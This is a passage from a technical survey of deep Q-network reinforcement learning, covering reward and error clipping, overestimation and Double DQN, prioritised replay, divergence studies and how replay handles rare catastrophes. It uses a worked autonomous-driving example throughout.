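| Breakout | 339.3 (± 86.1) | 401.2 (± 26.9) |
| Seaquest | 6,309 (± 1,027) | 5,286 (± 1,310) |

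These figures come from the best network each team saved during training. Scores did not rise steadily, even with replay and a target network. Roderick and colleagues describe a Breakout agent that might average more than 400 points and then, after another long stretch of training, only about 200. Mnih and colleagues therefore kept the weights with the best test score.

Part of the explanation is that more accurate value estimates can give a worse policy. Roderick and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3. If the network estimates them at 0 and 1, it picks the better action, although both estimates are 2 too low. If further training changes the estimates to 2 and 1, the total squared error falls from 8 to 4, but the network now picks the worse action.

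Such reversals are most likely where the values are close together. Roderick and colleagues compared their best Breakout network with one that performed badly late in training. When the ball was still far from the paddle, the two networks gave similar values but preferred different actions. When the paddle had to move left at once or lose the ball, the values were much further apart. This is mildly reassuring for a vehicle, since braking for an obstacle is also urgent. But Breakout agents lose the ball constantly in training, and a network has much less data on an event that is rare.

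Saving the best network is a sensible precaution in any application, because only the frozen policy goes into use. But the test has to measure what matters in that application. Mnih and colleagues based their final scores on 30 games of up to five minutes each, with 5% of the actions chosen at random. By the formula for failure-free tests, a policy that completed 30 games without a particular failure could still fail that way in about one game in ten.

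### Reward clipping

Atari scores differ greatly in scale, and a learning rate that suits small rewards can be far too high for large ones. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 during training. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In their tests, they reported the original game scores.

In the driving example, clipping leaves the reward of 1 for progress unchanged and cuts the penalty for a collision from 100 to 1. Let V be the value of a clear road under the best policy. When there is an obstacle ahead, the two actions now have these values:

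Continue: 0.98 × (1 + 0.9V) − 0.02 × 1

Brake: 0.9V

Solving the equations as before gives V = 9.67, with values of 9.49 for continuing and 8.71 for braking. With the original rewards, the values were 6.45 for continuing and 7.63 for braking. The best policy for the clipped rewards never brakes, and it collides once every 300 steps on average. A table-based learner that met every condition of Watkins and Dayan's theorem would converge to the same policy, so this result doesn't depend on any training failure.

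The algorithm has a partial safeguard. In games where the player has several lives, Mnih and colleagues ended the training episode when the agent lost one, so that losing a life also meant losing all later rewards. Roderick and colleagues found this essential for matching the published results. Without it, their Seaquest agent did much worse throughout training, while their Breakout agent learned more slowly at first and eventually reached similar but more variable scores. The driving calculation already includes this effect, because a collision ends the trip. It is not enough there, because a 2% chance of losing future rewards worth about 9 is an expected loss of about 0.18, which is less than the reward for making progress.

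Experiments with Atari games show the same kind of distortion on a smaller scale. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared agents trained on clipped rewards with agents trained with Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards and rescales the targets to a standard range. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, although ghosts are worth more points. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

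Clipping persisted because it often works well in Atari games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that if all the nonzero rewards in a game are larger than 1, a clipped agent maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In many games this is a good substitute for the real objective, and sometimes easier to learn. Across 57 games, Pop-Art raised the median score by only 0.4% compared with clipping, though it raised the mean by 34%. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent did worse overall because it rushed to shoot a valuable mothership and advanced to the next level.

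Clipping also made gradient sizes more consistent across games, as intended. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical gradient size varied between games by a factor of more than a million. With clipping, the factor was almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art it was below 100. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a later alternative, which compresses large values instead of cutting them off, had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari games.

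For a single task like driving, an engineer can more simply divide all the rewards by 100, so that a collision gives a reward of -1 and progress gives 0.01. Clipping then leaves the rewards unchanged, and the best policy still brakes. However, the difference between continuing and braking on a clear road shrinks to 0.01, which may be hard for a network to estimate accurately while it is also learning about collisions.

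### Error clipping

The 2015 algorithm also limits the prediction error in each update to between −1 and 1. Mnih and colleagues reported that this made training more stable. Roderick and colleagues explain that it prevents any single batch from changing the weights drastically. The ablation did not vary this limit, so the published scores do not show how much it contributed.

Error clipping changes what the network learns about rare losses, even when the rewards keep their original size. Suppose the network estimates a value of 7.2 both for continuing towards an obstacle and for braking. If it continues, an uneventful pass has a target of 8.2 and an error of 1, while a collision has a target of −100 and an error of −107.2. Clipping changes the collision's error to −1, so a collision lowers the estimate only as much as an uneventful pass raises it, and uneventful passes are 49 times as common.

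The estimate x stops rising, on average, when the two effects balance:

0.98 × (8.2 − x) = 0.02 × 1, so x = 8.18

The correct value, given the same targets, is 6.04. With ordinary squared errors and a small step size, the estimate would settle around this value. With clipped errors, continuing looks better than braking, and neither more data nor smaller steps would correct the mistake. This is because minimising squared error gives the mean of the targets, whereas minimising absolute error gives their median. Mnih and colleagues note that clipping amounts to using absolute error for all errors outside the range from −1 to 1. When 98% of the targets are 8.2, the median is 8.2 however bad the other 2% are.

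Dividing the rewards by 100 also largely solves this problem. The error after a collision is then about −1.06, so clipping removes little of it. The estimated value of continuing settles at 0.062, below the 0.072 for braking. An engineer using the algorithm for a safety-critical task needs to check the scale of the rewards against the clipping range, because the same penalty can determine the agent's choice or barely affect it, depending on the units.

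### What the buffer treats as equal

Even with suitable rewards, the network can learn only from the transitions it draws. In both papers, Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the buffer does not single out important transitions and always overwrites the oldest with the most recent. A record of a collision is as likely to be drawn as a record of an empty road. It is also overwritten after a million further steps, which matters most for events too rare to recur in that time. Mnih and colleagues suggested that a better method might favour the transitions from which the network can learn the most.

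## 2015 to 2018: overestimated values, prioritised replay and a count of divergences

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers at DeepMind changed how the deep Q-network computes its targets and how it samples the replay buffer. They also counted how often different versions of the algorithm produce impossible values. The change to the targets addressed overestimation, an upward bias that a target network does not remove.

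### Why the largest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose a vehicle on a clear road can choose among four lanes, each with a true value of 8.0. The network estimates these values as 7.6, 8.1, 8.5 and 7.8. The estimates average 8.0, but the Q-learning target uses the maximum, 8.5. With γ = 0.9, the target for the action that led to this road is 0.45 too high.

Low estimates do not cancel out high ones, because the maximum ignores them. Take two equally good actions, and suppose each estimate is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The larger estimate is too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters it is 1 too high, so the average excess is 0.5. If there are m equally good actions, and their errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average excess is

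(m − 1)/(m + 1)

This is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.82 for ten.

Thrun and Schwartz first analysed this bias in 1993. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that non-random errors also cause it. If m actions have the same true value and the estimates are correct on average but have a mean squared error of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the four-lane example C is 0.115, so the excess must be at least 0.20, and it is actually 0.5. This holds whether the errors come from a noisy environment, a network that is too small or a lack of training.

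Van Hasselt and colleagues also fitted curves to exact values at a limited number of states. In each state, all ten actions had the same true value, but each action's curve was fitted to a different set of samples. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through every sample but were less accurate between samples, which made the overestimation worse. This suggests that a vehicle's value estimates are most likely to be too high in the situations with the least data.

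Bootstrapping then lets the excess accumulate, because each estimate is computed from the estimate at the next step. If the maximum adds 0.5 at every step, the total excess e satisfies e = γ(e + 0.5), which gives 4.5 for γ = 0.9 and 49.5 for γ = 0.99, the discount factor used in the Atari experiments.

Overestimation does harm when it differs between states, since an equal excess everywhere would not change the policy. Suppose the vehicle can take a familiar road, which the network correctly values at 8.0, or an unfamiliar one with a true value of 7.8. If the network's errors on the unfamiliar road add 0.6 to the maximum, its estimate is 8.4 and the vehicle takes the worse road. A vehicle still in training would then collect data there and could correct the mistake, whereas one with a frozen policy would repeat it.

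### Double DQN: one network chooses and the other values

In 2010, van Hasselt had proposed Double Q-learning, a remedy for overestimation when values are stored in tables. The learner keeps two tables and uses each transition to update one of them, chosen at random. To update the first table, it finds the best next action in the first table but looks up that action's value in the second. In the four-lane example, the learner picks the third lane because the first table's estimate for it, 8.5, is the highest. The second table was updated from different transitions, so its estimate for that lane is not especially likely to be too high, and might be 7.9.

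Double DQN, the 2016 version for deep networks, uses the two networks that the algorithm already has:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; w⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; w)

The online network chooses the action and the target network estimates that action's value. Their errors are still not independent, because the target network is an earlier copy of the online network. Immediately after each copy, the networks are identical and the formula is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, so van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a tuned version that copied the weights a third as often.

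Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the original deep Q-network overestimated its values in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose extremely high. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. They concluded that overestimation had caused the instability, which might have been mistaken for an effect of the deadly triad.

Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% on the human-tester scale, but it did not help in every game. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix and fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. In Pong, the original network played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

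A second test started the agents from 100 positions in a human expert's games. The median score was 47.5% for the original network and 88.4% for Double DQN. Both did worse than from the usual starting positions, which suggests that they relied partly on familiar situations. The comparison is not exact, because games in this test could last 30 minutes instead of five.

Much of the bias also remains with Double DQN. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained it on 57 games with five runs each and found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their alternative trains two value functions, each supplying values for the other's targets. It reduced overestimation in 42 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47.

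Their results also show that reducing overestimation does not always improve play. In their main version, the two functions share most of a network. Fully separate networks reduced overestimation further and often produced underestimates, but the improvement in the typical score over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%.

### Prioritised replay

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, drew transitions according to how much the network might learn from them, as Mnih and colleagues had suggested. Since there is no direct way to measure this, they used the size of the latest prediction error δ. In the main version, the priority of transition i is pᵢ = |δᵢ| plus a small constant, and the probability of drawing it is

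P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

The exponent α sets how strongly priority affects sampling. With α = 0 every transition is equally likely to be sampled, and with α = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority. Schaul and colleagues used 0.6. They also tested a version in which priority depends only on a transition's rank by error, so that one huge error cannot dominate the sampling.

Suppose a buffer holds 999 ordinary transitions with errors of 0.1 and one collision with an error of 10. Uniform replay would give the collision 0.1% of the draws. Prioritised replay with α = 0.6 would give it about 1.6%, or 16 times as many. If errors were clipped as in the Atari experiments, its share would be 0.4%.

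Replaying unusual transitions more often distorts the averages the network learns. In the earlier driving calculation, 2% of attempts to continue towards an obstacle ended in a collision, and the correct estimate was 6.04. If collisions made up 10% of the replayed attempts, the estimate would be 0.9 × 8.2 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.62. This error makes the vehicle more cautious, but replaying rare good outcomes too often would make the estimate too high.

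To correct for this, Schaul and colleagues multiplied each update by an importance-sampling factor, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer:

cᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

With β = 1, a collision that the algorithm draws 16 times as often counts one sixteenth as much each time. Its total influence is the same as under uniform replay, but it is spread over more, smaller steps. This suits a neural network, because a gradient is reliable only for small changes to the weights. Schaul and colleagues raised β from 0.4 to 1 by the end of training, when they expected the bias to matter most. At β = 0.4, the collision has about five times its influence under uniform replay.

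In tests with human starting positions, prioritised replay improved the original deep Q-network's score in 41 of 49 games and raised the median score from 48% to 106%. Adding it to a tuned Double DQN raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%. The combined agent matched Double DQN's best performance in 38% of the training time.

Schaul and colleagues also tested prioritised sampling on rare examples outside reinforcement learning. They removed 99% of the training images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then tested a classifier on all ten digits equally. Prioritised sampling did almost as well as a method that knew which digits were rare and weighted them 100 times as heavily. The result is encouraging for rare events, but each image had a fixed correct label, whereas a Q-network's targets depend on its own estimates. The training set also still contained some rare images, and no sampling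 method can replay an event that is missing from the buffer.

Uniform replay may never draw some of the transitions stored in the buffer. With eight draws per transition on average, the chance of missing a particular one is about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. Prioritised replay largely prevents this by giving new transitions the highest priority, so the network very probably trains on each at least once. However, it updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. If the first error is small, the transition may leave the buffer before it is drawn again, even if it has become informative in the meantime.

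Prediction errors are also an imperfect guide to what the network can still learn. The vehicle cannot predict which 2% of its attempts will end in a collision, so each collision still has an error of about 106 even after the network has learned the correct average of 6.04. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) makes the general objection that such errors can be hard to tell apart from errors that more training would remove. An engineer may be happy to see collisions replayed indefinitely, but transitions with randomly noisy rewards could also keep high errors and crowd the collisions out. Later methods prioritise dangerous transitions directly.

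Follow-up studies have had mixed results. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tested prioritised replay on a chain of 50 states with a reward at one end. When they used a table to estimate the values of a fixed policy, prioritised replay learned faster than uniform replay. With a small neural network, the simplest prioritised version became much less accurate early in training. Their explanation is that it drew the rewarding transition so often that the network also raised its estimates for nearby states, which created new errors to replay. Updating the target network less often reduced the problem.

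When the agent also had to choose its own actions, none of their prioritised versions consistently beat uniform replay. This suggests that the benefit of prioritisation depends on the task. These tasks are much smaller than Atari games, so the results do not overturn Schaul and colleagues' findings.

### Multi-step returns and Rainbow

A third change reduces the amount of bootstrapping. A multi-step target adds up the rewards from n consecutive steps before it uses an estimate:

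y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a; w⁻)

Here sₙ is the state after n steps. In the two-state example where the learner updates only A, the target becomes 2γⁿw. With γ = 0.9 and n = 10 this is about 0.7w, so the weight shrinks towards the correct value instead of growing. With γ = 0.99 the target is still 1.81w, and the weight diverges.

Even then, the longer target greatly reduces the build-up of overestimation, because the maximum is taken once every ten steps instead of at every step. The total excess satisfies e = γ¹⁰(e + 0.5), which gives about 4.7 for γ = 0.99, compared with 49.5 for one-step targets.

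The drawback is that the n rewards come from the actions the agent took, which might differ from those the current policy would choose. If the agent explores with a random action 10% of the time, 61% of ten-step sequences include at least one random action after the first. Suppose a vehicle changes lanes safely and then, five steps later, fails to brake because of a random action and crashes. The ten-step target for the lane change includes the penalty for the crash, even though the current policy would have avoided it. Multi-step targets also vary more, since they include the randomness of several steps.

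In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined Double Q-learning, prioritised replay and three-step returns with three other improvements, including predicting a probability distribution over returns instead of a single average. The combined agent reached a median of 223% over 57 games, compared with 79% for the original deep Q-network. The researchers then removed one component at a time.

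Removing either prioritised replay or multi-step returns caused the largest drops in the median, and the full agent did better than either reduced version in 53 of the 57 games. Removing Double Q-learning made little difference to the median. When Hessel and colleagues compared predictions with actual returns, they found that the agent underestimated returns rather than overestimating them. It could only predict returns between −10 and 10, while actual returns were often above 10. They suggest that this limit had already counteracted the upward bias.

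In the driving example, a range of values too narrow to include the worst outcome can have the same effect as reward clipping. If the rewards were unclipped but the lowest value in the range were −10, a collision would count as −10 instead of −100. Solving the equations with that penalty gives a value of 9.08 for continuing towards an obstacle and 8.47 for braking, so the best policy would never brake.

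Rainbow's ablations compare scores, and all versions kept a target network, so the ablations do not show how often the value estimates become unstable or which components prevent the instability.

### Counting divergences across 57 games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, their 2018 paper, van Hasselt and colleagues measured this directly. They varied four parts of the algorithm:

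- Four types of target, which differ in whether the online network or the target network chooses the next action and which of them values it.
- Returns of one, three or ten steps.
- Four network sizes.
- Four strengths of prioritisation (α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2), with and without the importance-sampling correction. The correction has no effect when α = 0, so this gives seven options.

Together these make 4 × 3 × 4 × 7 = 336 settings. With three runs per setting on each of 57 games, the study included about 57,000 training runs.

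Reward clipping and the discount factor were the same as in 2015, so all true values had to lie between −100 and 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the term soft divergence for any run in which an estimate went outside this range. This test is lenient because realistic values in most games are much smaller.

No run diverged without bound, meaning that none produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. The two-state example that grows by 8% per update would exceed the range of a standard 32-bit number after about 1,150 updates, and each Atari run made about 1.2 million. This may be partly because the study used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the step size, here 0.0001, however large the error is. In the two-state example, the steps grow in proportion to the error.

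Soft divergence was common, and its frequency depended strongly on the type of target.

| Type of target | Chooses the next action | Values that action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online network | Online network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Online network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Target network | Target network | Among the two lowest rates |
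| Double Q-learning | Online network | Target network | About 10% |

The 2015 deep Q-network uses target Q-learning, and Double DQN uses double Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues invented inverse double Q-learning to separate two effects. Like Double DQN, it uses one network to choose an action and another to value it, which reduces overestimation. But it takes the values from the online network, so an update can still raise its own target immediately.

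Splitting the two roles lowered the divergence rate from 61% to 33%, and also taking the values from the delayed copy lowered it to about 10%. The 2016 conclusion that overestimation causes instability was therefore only part of the explanation, since the target network has a separate stabilising effect. These percentages are averages over all the settings, including some that few engineers would choose, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a well-tuned system would fail.

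### Return length, network size and prioritisation

Longer returns had the largest effect. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs with one-step targets showed soft divergence, compared with 21% with ten-step targets. The other three types of target also became more stable as returns lengthened. This fits the theory of the deadly triad, since longer returns mean less bootstrapping.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected the rate to fall as networks grew, because a network with more weights can keep states apart, more as a table does. Instead, the rate for plain Q-learning rose from 53% with the smallest networks to 67% with larger ones. For double Q-learning it stayed at about 10% for all sizes. Larger networks may overestimate more for the same reason as the more flexible curves in the 2016 curve-fitting experiment, which had larger errors between samples. This would also explain why the rate did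 not rise with double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation.

Prioritisation made training less stable. The divergence rate rose from 52% with uniform replay to 77% with the strongest prioritisation for plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Leaving out the importance-sampling correction raised the rate by up to a further 10%, mainly when prioritisation was strong. The strongest setting, α = 2, is far above the 0.6 that Schaul and colleagues recommended, but an engineer who replays rare events more often should still expect to lose some stability, even with Double DQN.

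### Values that pass a million and recover

In many runs, the estimates quickly grew to more than a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues compare this with the version of the two-state example with a second adjustable weight, u, which starts at zero. The estimates are w(1 + u) for state A and w(2 + u) for state B, and the correct values are still zero.

The recovery is easiest to follow when γ = 0.9, the steps are small, and A and B are updated equally often. At first u is close to zero, and w grows as in the original example. The errors that make w grow also increase u, at a rate proportional to w², so u rises faster as the estimates get larger. As u rises, the ratio of B's estimate to A's falls from 2 to less than 1.5. Once u passes about 2.35, the downward corrections at B outweigh the upward ones at A, and w shrinks to zero.

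A deep network has many more weights that could respond to large errors in this way. The Atari runs showed the same growth and recovery, although this does not prove that the cause was the same. Normal values at the end of training therefore do not rule out extreme ones earlier, and a sudden rise during training is not always a reason to abandon a run.

Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length for these games, so the study could not show whether recovered values would stay normal. Later work on a different algorithm suggests that they might not. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) describes five runs that trained a simulated humanoid to run, with 32 updates per step instead of one update every four steps. The estimates diverged at arbitrary times, not only at the beginning. They diverged even for states and actions in the training data, where a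 network should be most accurate.

### Soft divergence and scores

Settings that produced unrealistic value estimates usually scored lower, but not always. Some plain Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, at least ten times the possible maximum. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that these estimates were too high but still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The correlation does not establish that high estimates caused the low scores, since a setting such as strong prioritisation could affect both.

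The scores are a coarse measure. For each setting, van Hasselt and colleagues took the median over 57 games, which would stay the same if the agent scored nothing in its 28 worst games. Each game's score is also an average, which can hide rare failures. The study therefore links impossible values to poor average play, but it does not test whether a policy from a stable run acts safely in situations that were rare in training.

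The best-scoring setting combined plain Q-learning targets, which had the most soft divergence of any target type overall, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. The study does not explain why plain Q-learning scored best, but the other choices make the result less surprising. Ten-step returns had already removed much of the instability, and uniform replay avoided the extra instability from prioritisation. A target network therefore had less instability to reduce, but it still delayed the spread of new information because its values were up to 2,500 steps out of date.

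Such a delay matters most in short runs. The best setting averaged 2,145 points in Seaquest, for example, while the 2015 deep Q-network reached 5,286 after full-length training. The best return length may also change as training continues. When Hessel and colleagues compared one, three and five steps for Rainbow, three and five did well at first, but three was best by the end.

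## 2016 to 2026: how replay treats rare catastrophes

In the 2015 deep Q-network, a transition stays in the million-step replay buffer for 250,000 updates, and the algorithm draws it about eight times. If a vehicle has a single accident during training, an average of one update in 31,250 includes it, so the network trains on about a million other samples between two draws of the accident.

### How far the penalty spreads

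The mistake that causes an accident often comes several steps before the collision. On an icy road, braking may be useless once the obstacle is close, so the vehicle has to learn to slow down earlier. With one-step targets, the penalty for the collision spreads back one step at a time. The algorithm must draw the collision, then the transition before it, then the one before that, and each draw takes another 31,250 updates on average. If the values are in a table, so that updating one state's value doesn't change any other, and each draw fully corrects its entry, the penalty spreads over about 250,000/31,250 = 8 steps, counting the collision, before the algorithm overwrites the records.

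Eight steps are eight seconds for a vehicle that makes one decision per second, but only about half a second at the Atari rate of 15 decisions per second. The number varies by chance, but the penalty has less than a 1% chance of reaching 16 steps. With an update period of 10,000, the target network reduces the average to about seven, because a corrected estimate cannot affect the targets until the next copy. Smaller corrections also weaken the penalty. With a step size of 0.1, eight draws move the estimate for the collision only 57% of the way to its target.

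Multi-step returns carry the penalty further back. Eight draws in the right order cover about 24 steps with three-step returns and about 80 with ten-step returns. Repeated accidents also help if they follow the same path. With 100 such accidents in the buffer, the algorithm draws each step of that path about once every 310 updates, and the penalty can spread back hundreds of steps. When Q-values are stored in a table, 100 accidents that each followed a different path don't help in this way.

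A neural network also generalises, so one draw of the collision lowers its estimates for similar states, including those just before the collision. The penalty can therefore spread much faster than in a table. But the million other samples drawn before the collision is drawn again update the same weights, and most of them show similar roads with no accident.

Error clipping reduces the effect of each draw. Suppose the table's estimate for continuing towards an obstacle is 7.2, the same as for braking, and the step size is 0.1. Eight draws of a collision with a target of −100 lower the estimate to about −54. If the algorithm clips each error to −1, the same eight draws lower it only to 6.4. The algorithm also draws each uneventful pass about eight times, so one such pass with a target of 8.2 then brings the estimate back to 7.2. Without clipping, returning to 7.2 takes 40 draws, or about five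 uneventful passes.

### How a safer policy loses its records of accidents

Once a vehicle learns to avoid collisions, it stops adding them to its replay buffer. Suppose it brakes for every obstacle and no longer explores. After a million steps, or about 12 days at one decision per second, the buffer contains no examples of the vehicle continuing towards an obstacle, whether or not a collision followed. A table would keep its old value estimate for continuing, but a network's estimate keeps changing as its weights adjust to other states. On a clear road, continuing is worth 1 more than braking, and no data in the buffer prevents the network from extending this preference to obstacles.

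If that happens, the vehicle no longer brakes for any obstacle and collides about once every 300 steps. The new collisions join a million other records, so the algorithm is unlikely to draw one soon, and the vehicle would have about 25 collisions on average before the network trained on any of them. Prioritised replay would shorten this delay because it gives new transitions the highest priority. Once the network has trained on enough collisions, the vehicle brakes again, and the buffer gradually loses the new collision records too.

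Exploration can interrupt this cycle. If the vehicle acts at random 10% of the time, it continues towards 5% of obstacles and has about 170 collisions per million steps. These collisions keep examples of the danger in the data, but they are acceptable only in a simulator.

### Intrinsic fear

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new data destroys what a network learned from old data. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that it can make a deep Q-network repeat fatal mistakes. In their game Adventure Seeker, the player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each move changes it by 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill, but a player who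 goes past either end falls off and the game ends. The solution is to move right when below some threshold near the top and left when above it.

The deep Q-network quickly learned a good policy. With further training, it collapsed to a policy that always moved right, which takes the player over the edge within about 75 steps. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which increases all the way to the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the network's failure rate levelled off above zero.

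Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger buffer would not solve the problem. Even if the algorithm keeps every transition, states that the policy no longer visits make up a shrinking share of the data. If an accident happens at step one million and the buffer has no size limit, the algorithm draws it about 18 times by step 10 million and about 18 more times by step 100 million. By then, only about one update in three million includes the accident.

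Their remedy adds a second network, F, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this prediction from the target:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′; w) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty, and the formula leaves out the discount factor. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the states just before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. F trains on equal numbers of states from both buffers, so danger states remain half of its data however rare they become. With a fear radius of 20, the penalty can apply directly to states up to 20 steps before the catastrophe, instead of having to spread back step by step.

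In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing because F predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20.

They also tried drawing catastrophic states more often without a fear model, which worked no better than the ordinary deep Q-network. One possible reason is that drawing a collision more often corrects its own value sooner, but the value of each earlier step is still updated only when that step is drawn.

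Results varied across three Atari games in which every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In Freeway, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand episodes while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly, which is evidence of faster learning rather than less forgetting. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as it did without it.

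### What a fear model distorts

Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent optimises. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate, the new policy loses at most λε in average reward per step, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04. In the driving example, however, the vehicle faces an obstacle in one step out of six even under the best policy. If obstacles count as danger states, the limit is 6.7, which guarantees nothing because average reward cannot exceed 1. The theorem also does not limit the number of catastrophes.

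Training F on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states inflates its predictions. Suppose one state in 1,000 is a danger state, and a particular situation leads to a catastrophe 1% of the time. The equal mix multiplies the odds of danger by 999, from 1:99 to about 10:1, so a perfectly trained F would output 91% for a 1% risk. An engineer can use the output as a warning score but not as an estimate of the accident rate.

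Danger labels can also become outdated when the policy changes. A transition remains accurate because it records how the environment responded to an action, but a danger label also depends on what the agent did next. A state near the top of the hill may have led to a fall under an early policy and be harmless under a later one. If the danger buffer keeps every record, F continues to train on the old label.

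### Catastrophes after an agent has mastered Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found in *Trial without Error* that a large penalty does not prevent forgetting either. In their method, a person watches an agent play an Atari game for about four hours and blocks any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person and takes over. For comparison, they trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing it. In all three games, these agents kept causing catastrophes at a rate that did not appear to approach zero.

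In Pong, Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty exceeded any reward the agent could gain from the rest of the game. To find out why the catastrophes continued, they counted how often a trained agent attempted one while the Blocker was active. They switched learning on or off by changing the learning rate, and compared an agent that sampled actions from its network's probabilities with one that always took the most probable action.

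| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 (± 0.004) |
| On | Most probable | 0.079 (± 0.017) |
| Off | Random | 0.003 (± 0.001) |
| Off | Most probable | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the attempts, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability the network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued.

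This agent used A3C, which learns from new experience as it arrives and has no replay buffer. The test therefore shows that continued training can cause forgetting even without a buffer to overwrite, but not whether replay makes forgetting better or worse. Only the Space Invaders agent used replay, with Double DQN and a buffer of a million transitions. It also kept causing catastrophes, by shooting its own defensive barriers. But reward clipping limited the penalty to 1, so some of these catastrophes may have been worthwhile under the clipped rewards. The researchers did not repeat the learning-rate test in this game.

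Freezing a policy also stops learning, so a vehicle with a frozen policy cannot forget anything on the road. However, its safety depends on when the policy was frozen. A network saved when its probability of taking a catastrophic action in some situation was 0.3 would be much more dangerous than one saved when that probability was one in a billion, but their scores might be similar if the situation were rare.

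Records of catastrophes also quickly became scarce as the Pong agent learned. During the human's four hours, about one observation in 166 involved an attempted catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, after 200,000 frames, the rate was about one in 100,000. In a buffer of a million transitions, the number of records would fall from about 6,000 to 10. Saunders and colleagues calculate that at the lower rate, a person would have needed 110 days to collect the 120 examples of catastrophes that the Blocker trained on.

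They studied only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. They note that losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. Such mistakes are the hardest to learn from when a single record is sampled only a few times.

### Failures that random tests miss

Rare failures complicate testing as well as training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained some agents to drive a simulated racing car without hitting a wall and others to keep a simulated humanoid robot on its feet. The driving agents learned on-policy. The humanoid agents used D4PG, an off-policy method that normally trains from a replay buffer, so only the humanoid results are direct evidence about learning with replay.

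After slightly under 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a buffer of a million transitions holds about 1,000 full-length episodes. At that failure rate, the buffer would contain no falls 99% of the time. Exploration makes falls more common during training, but those falls differ from the final policy's.

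To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in training, when it failed more often. In each round, they sampled 1,000 starting conditions for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

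| Task | Random tests: median episodes to find a failure | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Where this holds, early failures are worth storing separately for tests, since the replay buffer eventually overwrites them.

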